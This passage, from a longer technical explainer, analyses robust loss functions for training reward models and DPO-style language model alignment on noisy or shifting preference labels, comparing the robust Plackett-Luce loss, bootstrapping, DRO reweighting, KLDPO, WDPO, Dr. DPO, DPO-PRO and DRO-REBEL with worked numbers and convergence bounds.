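| C, A, B | 2.72 → 2.82 | −0.40 → −0.50 | −0.51 → −0.41 | +0.91 → +0.91 |
| C, B, A | 3.72 → 3.72 | −1.40 → −1.40 | +0.49 → +0.49 | +0.91 → +0.91 |

For the label A, B, C, the model's ranking matches the labeller's. The correction halves the upward push on A and weakens the downward push on C, so the scores spread out more slowly. It also stops them from spreading indefinitely. Stretching the scores always lowers the nominal loss, but for three evenly spaced scores the correction is exactly 3ρ times the gap between neighbours, so it grows as they spread. The robust loss therefore falls from 1.02 at 2-1-0 to 0.87 at 4-2-0, then rises to 1.00 at 6-3-0. If the network could set the three scores freely and always saw the same label, training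 would settle with A 1.59 ahead of B and B 2.29 ahead of C. The model would then give A an 82% chance of coming first.

For the label C, B, A, the model ranks the responses in exactly the reverse order. The recorded ranking is the worst ranking, so the correction is zero and the label has its full effect on the update. If that label is a mistake, the robust loss does not protect against it on this step.

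The label C, A, B wrongly puts C first. The worst ranking also puts C first, so mixing the two leaves the upward push on C's score at 0.91. The correction changes only the second stage, where it weakens the correct preference for A over B, so A's score falls slightly faster than under the nominal loss.

**The robust loss therefore limits the model's confidence without detecting or discarding suspected errors.** This conclusion comes from the formula, not an experiment. A label that strongly contradicts the model gets a smaller correction than one that confirms it, whereas a method for filtering out mistakes would do the opposite.

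The loss could still reduce the harm from false winners later in training. Once the network ranks C first in this list, matching the faulty label, the correction starts to hold C's score down. It does the same to correctly labelled winners, so the loss helps only if it restrains false winners more. This may happen because correct labels reinforce each other across many prompts and so need only moderate score gaps, whereas the network needs a large gap on a single list to fully memorise an isolated mistake. A cap on gaps would then interfere more with learning the mistakes than with learning the correct labels. If the mistakes share a pattern, such as a preference for long answers, they also reinforce each other and this advantage disappears.

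The correction for a list also differs from the sum of the corrections for its pairs. In the swap formula, the change in loss from reversing two responses depends on R, and therefore on the other responses below them. For the label A, B, C, the PL correction at ρ = 0.1 is 0.30. Splitting the list into three pairs and applying the two-response formula to each would add 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 2), or 0.40.

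### A reversed ranking or a random one?

Ordinary label smoothing spreads the moved probability evenly over the alternatives. For rankings, this means mixing the recorded label with a uniformly random order. With two responses, the only alternative to the recorded order is its reverse, so label smoothing and the robust loss differ only in how the amount of smoothing is expressed, as long as the model agrees with the label. With three or more responses, they give different results. The table compares them on the 2-1-0 list, with a weight of 0.1 on either the random or the worst ranking.

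| | Nominal | Mixed with a random ranking | Mixed with the worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, label A, B, C | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Push on A | +0.33 | +0.25 | +0.16 |
| Push on C | −0.36 | −0.28 | −0.23 |
| Final gap between A and B | No limit | 2.30 | 1.59 |
| Final gap between B and C | No limit | 2.67 | 2.29 |
| Loss, label C, B, A | 3.72 | 3.58 | 3.72 |

The worst-case version restrains the scores more for the same weight, partly because one in six random rankings is the recorded one, so a weight of 0.1 on random rankings moves only 0.083 of the probability. Raising that weight to 0.12 corrects for this, but the final gaps, about 2.1 and 2.5, are still wider than in the worst-case version.

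Mixing in a random ranking also slightly softens every label, including the contradictory C, B, A, whose loss drops to 3.58. The worst-case version leaves that label unchanged. A random ranking probably better represents a careless annotator, who is unlikely to reverse a whole list by accident. But using the reversed ranking guarantees an upper limit on the expected loss for every kind of error within the radius, including kinds nobody thought to model.

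There are less extreme options between these two. Goibert and Dohmatob also tried moving the probability to the most plausible wrong class instead of the least plausible. The equivalent for rankings would swap the two adjacent items with the closest scores, which resembles an error between nearly tied items. Wu and colleagues list richer sets of possible labels as future work. A set that limited both how much probability could move and how far a ranking could change would rule out full reversals.

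### The same ball with the opposite aim

Label relaxation, which Lienen and Hüllermeier introduced in 2021, uses the same ball around a recorded label as the robust loss, but takes the most favourable label in the ball instead of the worst. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* describes it as giving zero loss to any prediction inside the ball and penalising a prediction outside according to its distance from the ball. For two responses and a radius of 0.1, the relaxation loss falls to zero once the model gives the recorded order a probability of 0.9. The robust loss is lowest at the same probability. Above 0.9, the relaxation loss stays at zero while the robust loss rises, which moves the model back towards 0.9.

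Another approach picks the label distribution that minimizes the loss. *Constrained Instance and Class Reweighting for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (2021) proves that, under a TV limit, this amounts to mixing the recorded class with the class that has the lowest loss. This method was already known as static bootstrapping. Applied to rankings, it would mix the label with the model's own preferred order. For the false winner in C, A, B, a weight of 0.1 would cut the loss from 2.72 to 2.52 and the push on C from 0.91 to 0.78.

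Bootstrapping thus discounts labels that contradict the model, whereas the robust loss keeps them at full strength. This discounting makes the model's existing errors harder to correct, because it also applies to accurate labels that contradict a mistaken model. The better choice depends on whether the model or the labeller is more likely to be right when they disagree, and early in training that will often be the labeller.

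### Using the loss in an explicit reward model

The derivation works for scores from any source, because the ball concerns the label and the swap proof only compares numbers. Wu and colleagues write the PL loss for an explicit reward before replacing the reward with the policy's log-ratio. To train a separate reward model, a developer would use the network's scalar output for each prompt and response as the score in step 1 of the algorithm and leave the other steps unchanged. For a reward model trained on pairs, like InstructGPT's, the only change is to add ρ × max(g, 0) to each pair's loss.

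When an explicit reward model is used for RLHF, the smaller score gaps keep the language model closer to its starting point. Under the usual objective, halving every reward gap has the same effect as doubling β. A developer who switched to the robust loss without retuning β could mistake the effect of staying closer to the starting point for a benefit of better rewards. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a batch avoids the problem, because shrinking all the gaps in proportion doesn't change the order.

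## What has been proved about training with this loss?

Wu and colleagues prove that training can bring the robust loss close to its minimum when the lists are fixed and the scores are linear in the model's parameters. When the language model in training writes the responses, they prove only that training gets near a point where the loss is almost flat. Neither result shows that the learned ranking is correct, and a short calculation for pairs shows that the robust loss can shrink or erase real differences between responses.

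### Fixed lists and linear scores

In offline training, the lists and their labels stay the same while the model learns. Wu and colleagues assume that each response has a fixed set of numerical features and that its score is a weighted sum of them, so training adjusts only the weights. A reward model fits this description if the developer trains only its last layer.

Under this assumption the robust loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex loss has no local minimum that is worse than the global one. The PL loss of a single ranking is a sum of logarithms of sums of exponentials, which are convex, minus the scores, which are linear, so it is convex. The worst-case loss is the largest of K! such losses, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex. Mixing the recorded and worst-case losses with weights 1 − ρ and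 ρ keeps the convexity, and so does averaging over lists.

With two responses and ρ = 0.1, the slope of the robust loss jumps from −0.5 to −0.4 as the score gap passes zero. This is consistent with convexity, which requires that the slope never decrease. Bootstrapping, which mixes the label with the model's own preferred order, takes a minimum where the robust loss takes a maximum. With the same weight of 0.1, the slope of its loss drops from −0.4 to −0.5 at zero, so that loss isn't convex and the guarantee doesn't apply.

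The valid slopes at a kink like this one are called subgradients, and their size limits the error that one training step can introduce. At each place in a ranking, the gradient is the weighted average of the remaining responses' features minus the features of the recorded pick. If no feature vector is longer than b, each place adds at most 2b to the gradient's length, so the gradient for a ranking with K places has length at most 2Kb. The robust loss's subgradient is an average of two such gradients, so the same limit applies at every radius.

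The theorem covers a method that takes small steps, pulls the weights back whenever their length exceeds a limit B, and averages the weights over the run. After T steps, the expected robust loss exceeds its minimum by at most

4 × B × K × b / √T

Wu and colleagues add a term for sampling noise, but the limit on each subgradient already accounts for it. If B and b are both 1, each list has four items, and each step uses one list, training takes at most 25,600 steps to reach an excess loss of 0.1 and four times as many to reach 0.05. In general, the number of lists grows as 1/ε², where ε is the excess loss the developer will tolerate. This is the standard rate for convex losses with kinks, and the bound is no worse for the robust loss than for the nominal one.

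### When the language model writes the responses

In online training, the current policy writes K responses to each prompt, a judge such as a fixed reward model ranks them, and the policy is updated before it writes more. Changing the parameters affects both which lists appear and the loss on each list, so the objective is no longer convex.

Li and colleagues show this with a prompt that has only two possible responses, A and B. The policy generates A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)), so A becomes more likely as θ increases. For each comparison, the policy generates two responses independently. The robustness penalty is proportional to the absolute value of θ if the responses differ and zero if they are the same.

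| θ | Chance that the responses differ | Average penalty, before scaling by the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

A convex function with these values at 0 and 2 would be at most 0.21 at 1. By θ = 4, the policy writes A 98% of the time and rarely produces two different responses to compare. It can therefore lower the penalty by producing less varied responses, without narrowing the gap between A and B.

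The online loss is still weakly convex, which means that adding a steep enough bowl, (κ/2) times the squared length of the parameter vector, makes it convex. The constant κ limits how sharply the loss can curve downwards. Wu and colleagues derive

κ = K² × b² × (8 + log K + 2 × D × b)

where D is the furthest that the parameters can move from those of the reference model. With b and D both 1, κ is about 43 for pairs and 182 for lists of four.

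The gradient also needs an extra term, which Wu and colleagues compute by multiplying each list's robust loss by the gradient of the log-probability that the policy writes that list. Statisticians call this second gradient the score function, which is unrelated to a response's score. The extra term makes the policy less likely to write lists with a high robust loss. Without it, training would treat the lists as if they came from a fixed dataset. The term can be much larger than the rest of the gradient. For lists of four with b and D at 1, the proof bounds its length by 108 and the length of the other terms combined by 8.

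Without convexity, the theorem guarantees only a nearly flat point, and kinks in the loss make flatness hard to measure. The function |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum, so its slope is as steep 0.001 away from the minimum as it is 10 away. The Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the loss, avoids this problem. Its value at a point x is the minimum, over all points y, of the loss at y plus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between x and y. For |x|, with half the squared distance as the penalty, the envelope's slope at 0.001 is only 0.001. In general, a small envelope slope means that the original loss is almost flat at some nearby point, which may be a poor local minimum or a saddle. Li and colleagues note that finding this nearby point exactly requires solving another optimisation problem, and they describe an approximate method.

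Wu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of steps needed, which grows roughly as K⁶/ε². Of the six powers of K, two come from κ and four from the limit on the squared gradient. Doubling the list length multiplies the bound by at least 64. With b, D and the initial distance from the minimum loss all set to 1, and ε at 0.1, the formula gives about 260 million steps for pairs and 28 billion for lists of four. These figures are useless for planning, because the online experiments took about three hours per model on eight consumer graphics cards. Since they are upper limits, they also don't show that longer lists are this much harder to train on. The bound does show that the number of steps need not grow as fast as K! does.

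### How the rates compare with other robust methods

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) studies dataset-level robustness, where the worst case reweights training examples instead of reordering a list. The table lists its result for reward models and DPO alongside the others, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Analysis | What the worst case changes | What training approaches | Samples needed |
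|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, offline | The ranking of each list | The lowest robust loss | 1/ε² |
| Mandal and colleagues, offline | The weight of each comparison | The lowest robust loss | 1/ε⁴ |
| Wu and colleagues, online | The ranking of each list | A nearly flat point | 1/ε² |
| Li and colleagues, online | The preference probability for each pair | A nearly flat point | 1/ε² |

At ε = 0.1, the two offline rates differ by a factor of 100. Both methods need about 1/ε² steps, but each step of Mandal and colleagues' method needs a batch of about 1/ε² comparisons, because the worst reweighting depends on the whole dataset and a small batch gives a biased estimate of it. Wu and colleagues can compute the worst ranking of a list exactly from that list alone. Their better rate therefore comes largely from solving an easier problem, and their loss offers no guarantee if the mix of prompts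 changes. Both rates are upper bounds, so a better algorithm or proof might narrow the difference.

In the table, ε is an excess loss in the offline rate but the squared slope of the Moreau envelope in the online rate. Getting the slope itself below 0.1 therefore requires ε = 0.01, which takes 100 times as many steps as ε = 0.1.

The two online analyses are more similar, but Li and colleagues cover only pairs. They also assume that the ordinary loss is smooth, whereas Wu and colleagues derive everything they need from the linear scores. Both papers construct their gradient estimates explicitly, although Wu and colleagues present this as another advantage of their own analysis.

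All four results assume linear scores or the equivalent for policies, but the language model experiments fine-tune neural networks, whose losses aren't convex even on fixed lists. Mandal and colleagues say that for nonlinear reward models they can guarantee only that training reaches a stationary point, unless the loss meets further conditions. In that case they also keep the best model from the run instead of averaging the parameters, because averaging is justified only when the loss is convex.

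### Does a low robust loss mean the right order?

The offline theorem holds even at a radius of 1, where the robust loss is the loss of the worst ranking. That loss is lowest when every response has the same score, so training can fully meet the guarantee and still produce a model that does not rank the responses. Wu and colleagues prove nothing about recovering the true scores or their order. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved earlier that training recovers the true reward, but only for the ordinary loss.

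In an idealised case, with unlimited labels and a model that can set each score gap freely, the formula for the robust loss on pairs determines the best gap. If a share p of the labels favours A, with p above one half, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of p × (1 − ρ), if that is above 0.5. Otherwise the best gap is zero. At ρ = 0.1, the model therefore gives both items the same score when the majority is below about 56%. For larger majorities, it keeps the order but sets a smaller gap than the label shares imply.

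The next table shows the gap that each method would learn if 10% of the labels were flipped at random. The last column is for a loss that includes the correct flip rate in its predictions.

| True gap | Ordinary loss | Robust loss, ρ = 0.1 | Correct noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.37 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.2 |

**The flips shrink the gaps, and the robust loss shrinks them further.** The robust loss also fails to recover the order of the closest pair, which ordinary training gets right. The noise model recovers the true gaps, but only because its assumption that the errors are random flips is correct. Chowdhury and colleagues, cited by Mandal and colleagues, derive a version of DPO from the same assumption.

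In this idealised case, the robust loss never corrects a pair that ordinary training puts in the wrong order. If most labels favour the worse response, ordinary training produces the wrong order, and training with the robust loss produces either the wrong order or possibly a tie. Any improvement in the order of pairs must therefore come from limited data or from a network that shares its parameters across prompts, which the calculation leaves out. The convergence theorems don't show whether either factor improves the order.

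In a small experiment by Li and colleagues, models scored well on a robust objective while learning very little. They trained simple policies to choose among 12 candidate responses per prompt, using a judge whose bias towards style shifted its preference probabilities by up to 0.075. Over ten runs, robust training lowered the average worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 but raised the loss under the true preferences from 0.6923 to 0.6931, which is the loss of a model that treats every comparison as a coin flip. The average difference between two responses' log-ratios fell from 0.49 to 0.0025, so the robust policy was less affected by the judge's bias because it barely moved from the reference model.

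## What changes when robustness covers the whole dataset?

Dataset-level robustness keeps every recorded label and changes how much each comparison counts in training. This suits cases where users will send different prompts from those in the training data. It works much less well when many labels are wrong, because a wrong label tends to have a high loss, and the worst case gives high-loss comparisons extra weight.

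### Reweighting a minibatch

Mandal and colleagues train an explicit reward model on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They put a TV ball of radius ρ around the distribution of training comparisons, each of which consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Their algorithm approximates the worst distribution in that ball one minibatch at a time:

1. Draw a minibatch and compute the loss of each comparison under the current reward model.
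2. Starting from equal weights, find the weights within TV distance ρ that give the highest average loss.
3. Update the reward model, using these weights on the gradients.

Step 2 requires little more than sorting the comparisons by loss. The worst case moves a total weight of ρ from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the comparison with the highest loss.

Suppose a minibatch has five comparisons with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 2.0. Ordinary training gives each a weight of 0.2, for a mean loss of 0.64. With ρ = 0.2, the easiest comparison drops to a weight of 0, the hardest rises to 0.4, and the mean loss becomes 1.02. In general,

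robust loss = (1 − ρ) × (mean loss without the easiest share ρ) + ρ × (largest loss)

which here is 0.8 × 0.775 + 0.2 × 2.0.

Because of the last term, the hardest comparison always receives at least ρ of the total weight, however large the minibatch. In a batch of n comparisons, it counts 1 + ρn times as much as usual. With a radius of ρ = 0.2, that is twice as much in a batch of 5 and 13.8 times as much in a batch of 64. A larger batch estimates the worst case more accurately, as the convergence theorem requires, but it also makes training depend more on one label.

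Mandal and colleagues apply the same idea when they train the language model against the finished reward model. The worst case then shifts weight to the prompts on which the policy earns the lowest reward, after subtracting the penalty for drifting from the reference model. However, pairwise training fixes only the score differences within a prompt, so a prompt may receive extra weight just because its scores all happen to be low, even if the policy answers it well.

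The researchers trained models based on Gemma-2B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct on the Unified-Feedback dataset, then tested them on other datasets, including HHH-Alignment and MT Bench. They report that robust training improved the reward models' accuracy on average, with a marked gain on reasoning. These tests show how the method handles a change in prompts, which is the problem it addresses, but not how it handles wrong labels. The algorithm can only reweight comparisons it already has, so any gain on a new kind of prompt depends on that prompt resembling the hard cases in the training data.

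### When the hardest comparison is a mistake

In the minibatch of five, a loss of 2.0 means the model gave the recorded winner a 14% chance of winning. If the annotator clicked the wrong response, the correct label would have a loss of only 0.15, making this one of the easiest comparisons in the batch. With the wrong label, the comparison accounts for 47% of the total push on score gaps in ordinary training and 66% in robust training at ρ = 0.2. The label-level loss doesn't correct the wrong label either, but it doesn't increase that label's influence.

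How often the highest losses are mistakes depends on how good the model already is. Suppose its scores are accurate and annotators flip 10% of labels at random. When a label contradicts the model, the chance that it is a flip rather than an ordinary Bradley-Terry reversal is 12% at a score gap of 0.2, 45% at a gap of 2 and 86% at a gap of 4. The loss on the contradictory label also rises with the gap, from 0.80 to 2.13 to 4.02. **With an accurate model, the labels that the worst case favours most are therefore the ones most likely to be wrong.**

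If the model was trained on few medical prompts and ranks the answers badly, however, accurate labels on those prompts will have high losses, and the developer wants to train harder on them. The developer can't tell from a high loss alone whether a case is rare and correctly labelled or common and mislabelled.

This conflict was familiar in machine learning before anyone applied DRO to preference data. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested DRO on large real tasks in which some groups of examples were more common at test time than in training. DRO performed relatively poorly and was severely unstable, and the researchers identified sensitivity to outliers as a direct cause. Their remedy, Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization (DORO), uses a modified risk function that keeps training from overfitting potential outliers. According to *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*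 (2024), each update filters out the worst-fitting examples and applies DRO to the rest. The developer chooses what share of the examples to filter out, which must be below one half.

DORO uses distances other than TV, but a TV version shows the effect. Removing the comparison with a loss of 2.0 and applying a radius of 0.2 to the remaining four gives a robust loss of 0.40 instead of 1.02. The comparison with a loss of 0.6 now receives the extra weight. This is a clear improvement if the removed label was wrong, but if the comparison came from one of the few medical prompts, training has discarded the case that most needed attention.

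*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also objects that DORO's training algorithm has no formal guarantee of convergence and that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. Because filtering by loss depends on the model being trained, it can miss mistakes the model has already learned.

In preference data, some high-loss labels carry useful information about uncertainty. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the fitted score gap is 0.41, and each label for B has a loss of 0.92, compared with 0.51 for each label for A. A filter that drops the highest-loss labels would remove the labels for B first and leave the model too confident in A.

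Reweighting groups of prompts instead of single comparisons would reduce the effect of isolated mistakes. If a group has 99 comparisons with losses of 0.3 and one with a loss of 2.0, its mean loss is only 0.317. But the developer has to define the groups, and a group labeled by unusually careless annotators would still get extra weight.

### WDPO and KLDPO: two other balls around the data

The remaining methods train language models rather than explicit reward models, so their scores are implicit DPO scores. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) proposes two of these methods for when future users' preferences differ from those in the training data. Both put a ball around the joint distribution of prompts, response pairs and labels, but they measure distance differently.

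KLDPO uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the ratios between two distributions' probabilities. Its worst case gives each comparison a weight proportional to

exp((loss − mean loss) / τ)

The temperature τ replaces the radius, and a lower temperature concentrates more weight on the harder comparisons. With τ = 1, the hardest of the five example comparisons gets a weight of 0.57 and the easiest 0.09, which raises the mean loss to 1.29. Unlike the TV method, KLDPO never reduces a weight to exactly zero, and it can increase the weight of every comparison with an above-average loss.

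The published experiments use temperatures far lower than 1, from 0.005 to 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the formula would give the hardest comparison in the example practically all the weight. At 0.005, a difference of 0.1 between two losses makes one weight about 485 million times the other. All pairs usually start DPO training with the same loss of 0.69, so their weights start equal. Once the losses separate, the weights can become so uneven that a single wrong label could dominate a batch.

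WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move and how far it must travel. This lets the worst case alter the comparisons themselves, for example by replacing a response with a similar one, while large changes use up more of the radius. The exact worst case is hard to compute, so Xu, Vemuri and colleagues use an approximation:

WDPO loss ≈ mean DPO loss + ρ × √(mean squared length of each loss's gradient with respect to its data)

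The added term penalises a model whose loss changes sharply when its inputs change slightly. The approximation is accurate when the radius shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Because text is discrete, an implementation has to measure changes to the inputs in a continuous representation, such as embeddings.

When scores are a weighted sum of features, each gradient's length is proportional to one minus the recorded winner's predicted probability. The hardest of the five comparisons would therefore contribute about 70% of the total inside the square root. WDPO can lower the penalty either by fitting that comparison better or by shrinking the weights on all features. Only the first makes a wrong label more influential, so wrong labels affect WDPO less directly than KLDPO.

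Xu, Vemuri and colleagues ran three sets of experiments:

- **Emotion.** They trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text, then tested it on mixtures that gave more weight to anger. DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training ones and degraded as they moved away, while both robust methods stayed stable.
- **Several objectives.** They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of objectives from a reward model called ArmoRM. Both robust methods beat DPO on five test objectives, including three that training had not used.
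- **General benchmarks.** They trained Llama models of three sizes on ArmoRM's overall scores. KLDPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's instruction-following result from DPO's 0.62 to as much as 0.75, and its mathematics result from 0.03 to as much as 0.24. Its result on multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36 or lower.

The benchmark gains are hard to interpret. The benchmarks measure ability rather than agreement with a new group of users, and the main results omit the models' scores before preference training. Those results therefore don't show whether KLDPO improved the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics or only avoided damage that DPO caused.

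The labels in these experiments also suit DRO unusually well. For the benchmark runs, the researchers generated ten responses per prompt and paired the one ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest. These pairs contain few near-ties and no careless clicks, so a high loss is more likely to mean that the model has something to learn. With human rankings, a high loss may instead come from noise in the labels.

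### Dr. DPO turns the weights around

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, set out to handle wrong labels with a method called Dr. DPO. They distinguish pointwise noise, meaning low-quality responses, from pairwise noise, meaning pairs in the wrong order. They argue that ordinary DPO already has some robustness to pointwise noise, which the coefficient β controls, and they add a second coefficient, β′, for pairwise noise. The Dr. DPO loss is

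−β′ × log(mean of exp(−loss / β′))

where each loss inside the mean is the ordinary DPO loss of one pair. Differentiating this expression gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(−loss / β′). **High-loss pairs therefore lose weight.** The sign inside the exponential is the opposite of KLDPO's, as the five example comparisons show.

| Loss | Ordinary weight | TV, ρ = 0.2 | KLDPO, τ = 1 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 |
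|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Mean loss with these weights | 0.64 | 1.02 | 1.29 | 0.34 |

Dr. DPO's formula uses the most favourable reweighting of the data, with a penalty for moving far from equal weights, although Wu, Xie and colleagues describe it as optimising against worst-case pairs. The favourable reweighting makes it similar to bootstrapping, which mixes a label with the model's own preference, and to DORO's filter. Dr. DPO reduces to ordinary DPO when β′ is very large, and almost ignores pairs that contradict the model when β′ is small.

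*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* reports that its method outperforms DPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text and in single-turn dialogue, with and without added noise. The method needs only one extra line of code, but like bootstrapping, it can make a model's existing errors harder to correct.

### DPO-PRO: uncertainty in the preference alone

Reweighting whole comparisons may also protect against unrealistic changes in the data. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) object in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that the worst case can emphasise very unlikely prompts or responses, which slows learning on the data that matter. They also argue that collecting more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses but not about human preferences, because people remain inconsistent. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore keeps the distribution of prompts and responses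 fixed and varies only the probability that one response beats the other.

Let q be the estimated share of annotators who prefer A to B. DPO-PRO uses a chi-squared ball, which allows any probability p for which (p − q)² is at most ρ × q × (1 − q). The worst value is then

p = q ± √(ρ × q × (1 − q))

with the sign that contradicts the model and a limit at 0 or 1. If q is 0.8 and ρ is 0.1, the worst probability is 0.67 when the model favours A and 0.93 when it favours B. Away from the limits, the loss equals the DPO loss plus √(ρ × q × (1 − q)) times the size of the score gap. Li and colleagues' pairwise loss for online training adds a penalty of the same form, but its strength doesn't depend on q. In DPO-PRO, the multiplier is 0.16 for an even split, 0.07 when 95% of annotators agree, and zero when they all agree.

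If a pair has only one human label, q is either 0 or 1 and DPO-PRO reduces to ordinary DPO, but the robust Plackett-Luce loss still limits the model's confidence. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating q from several annotators, repeated queries to an AI judge or a reward model's scores. A developer with one label per pair can replace 1 with a slightly lower value, but has to choose that value.

DPO-PRO also stops distinguishing some close pairs. If a model can set each gap freely, the best gap is zero when the majority is below about 65% at ρ = 0.1, or 54% at ρ = 0.008. This affects how to interpret the main experiment.

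Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Phi-3 model on prompts from UltraFeedback, with preference probabilities from the Eurus reward model. They simulated flipped labels by mixing each probability with its opposite. The table gives the percentage of answers that beat the dataset's preferred response, first according to the reward model and then GPT-4o mini.

| Judge and flip rate | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
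|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, none | 29.80 | 29.40 | 32.56 | 27.20 |
| Reward model, 30% | 28.23 | 29.14 | 27.76 | 27.04 |
| Reward model, 60% | 21.77 | 21.36 | 22.02 | 24.06 |
| GPT-4o mini, none | 43.77 | 44.85 | 43.24 | 40.33 |
| GPT-4o mini, 30% | 36.19 | 38.84 | 35.17 | 33.54 |
| GPT-4o mini, 60% | 26.97 | 25.51 | 28.75 | 27.97 |

At the 30% flip rate, the more realistic of the two, Dr. DPO does best and DPO-PRO does worse than ordinary DPO. The workshop paper's text claims that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but its reported numbers contradict this.

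When 60% of labels are flipped, most labels favour the worse response. Even a unanimous preference for A becomes a 40% preference for A. All the resulting probabilities lie between 40% and 60%, where DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 has a best gap of zero for every pair. Its advantage over DPO in that row probably comes from learning less from misleading data, not from recovering the correct preferences. Dr. DPO does worst there, as expected of a method that gives less weight to minority labels, which here are the correct ones.

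Kim, Verma and the same two colleagues also describe DPO-PRO in a separate conference paper, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), which cites the workshop paper as its extended version. The two papers share the UltraFeedback results, so these count as one experiment. The later paper correctly states that DPO-PRO does slightly worse than the baselines at the lower noise level.

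The two papers' public health results differ. In both, a language model writes a formula for deciding which mothers should receive phone calls from ARMMAN, a maternal health nonprofit. GPT-4o mini judged each pair of formulas ten times to estimate q. In the workshop paper, which used Llama 3 8B, DPO-PRO had a lower win rate than DPO without added noise (35.3% against 55.0%) but a higher one with 30% flips (63.9% against 45.0%). In the conference paper, which used Phi-3, DPO-PRO with the same radius beat DPO both without added noise (17.7% against 15.4%) and with 30% flips (14.4% against 13.8%). Every DPO-PRO setting in the conference paper also beat DPO when the resulting call schedules were scored with human-designed reward functions. The benefit without added noise seems to depend on the model and the test.

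### DRO-REBEL and the price of a large radius

*DRO-REBEL* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) applies dataset-level robustness to REBEL, which trains a language model by regression. REBEL adjusts the language model so that the scaled change in the log-probability difference between two responses matches the difference in their reward model scores. If the reward model scores response A 2 points above response B and the scaled change is 0.5, the loss is (0.5 − 2)², or 2.25. Wrong human rankings can affect this loss through the reward model, which DRO-REBEL takes as given.

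The uncertainty sets are Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared balls around the comparisons. The Wasserstein and KL versions use the same approximations as WDPO and KLDPO, with REBEL's squared error as the loss. For the chi-squared version, the standard formula is the minimum, over a threshold η, of

η + √((1 + ε) × mean of max(loss − η, 0)²)

where ε is the radius. Only comparisons with losses above the threshold receive weight. With ε = 0.2, the five example losses would get weights from 0.13 for the easiest to 0.37 for the hardest. (Sahu and Wells print 2ε instead of 1 + ε, but that expression has no minimum when ε is below one half.)

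Sahu and Wells tested the method on HH-RLHF and on the emotion and multi-objective tasks from the WDPO experiments. They report strong worst-case performance and better results than earlier DRO methods. The squared error may make outliers more troublesome, since an error of 4 produces 16 times the loss of an error of 1, and the worst-case objective then gives the larger loss more weight.

Sahu and Wells's theory of the radius applies more widely. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues proved earlier that the parameter error of WDPO and KLDPO falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the dataset, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data at the slower rate and four times as much at the faster one. Sahu and Wells prove the faster rate for the robust methods too, but only if the radius shrinks quickly as the dataset grows.

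The reason is a bound with two parts. The first is ordinary sampling error, which falls as 1/√n. The second is proportional to the square root of the largest difference between the robust loss and the ordinary loss. For a TV ball of radius ρ, that difference is at most ρ times the range of the losses. In the five-comparison example, it is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, which is the rise in loss from 0.64 to 1.02. For the second part to fall as 1/√n, the radius has to shrink as 1/n.

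A radius that small no longer offers the protection that motivated the method. The ball has to be larger to contain the distribution that produced the data with reasonable probability, a property Sahu and Wells call coverage. The next table uses their rates for 10,000 comparisons, with all constants set to 1.

| Distance | Radius for coverage | Radius for the faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
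| KL or chi-squared | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Wasserstein, data varying in 50 dimensions | 0.83 | 0.0001 |

With the radii in the last column, robust training behaves almost like ordinary training. With the coverage radii for total variation, KL or chi-squared, the proven rate falls back to n^(−1/4). Sahu and Wells present this trade-off as a theorem in their introduction, but later only conjecture that n^(−1/4) is the best rate under coverage.

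They illustrate it with a simulation of 15 groups of users, using a chi-squared ball around the groups' shares. For 10,000 comparisons, a standard statistical test gives a radius of about 0.0024 for 95% coverage. With radii chosen this way, the error fell more slowly, at a rate closer to n^(−1/4). Radii that shrank as 1/n² restored the faster rate but lost coverage.

The total-variation (TV) figure for coverage is too optimistic for free text. It relies on a result about cumulative distributions, which doesn't bound TV distance in general. If 10,000 prompts are all different and users could send billions of others, the observed distribution gives the others zero probability, so its TV distance from the true distribution is close to 1. The 1/√n rate makes sense for a fixed number of groups, as in the simulation, but a small TV ball around the observed distribution of individual prompts won't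 contain the distribution of future prompts.

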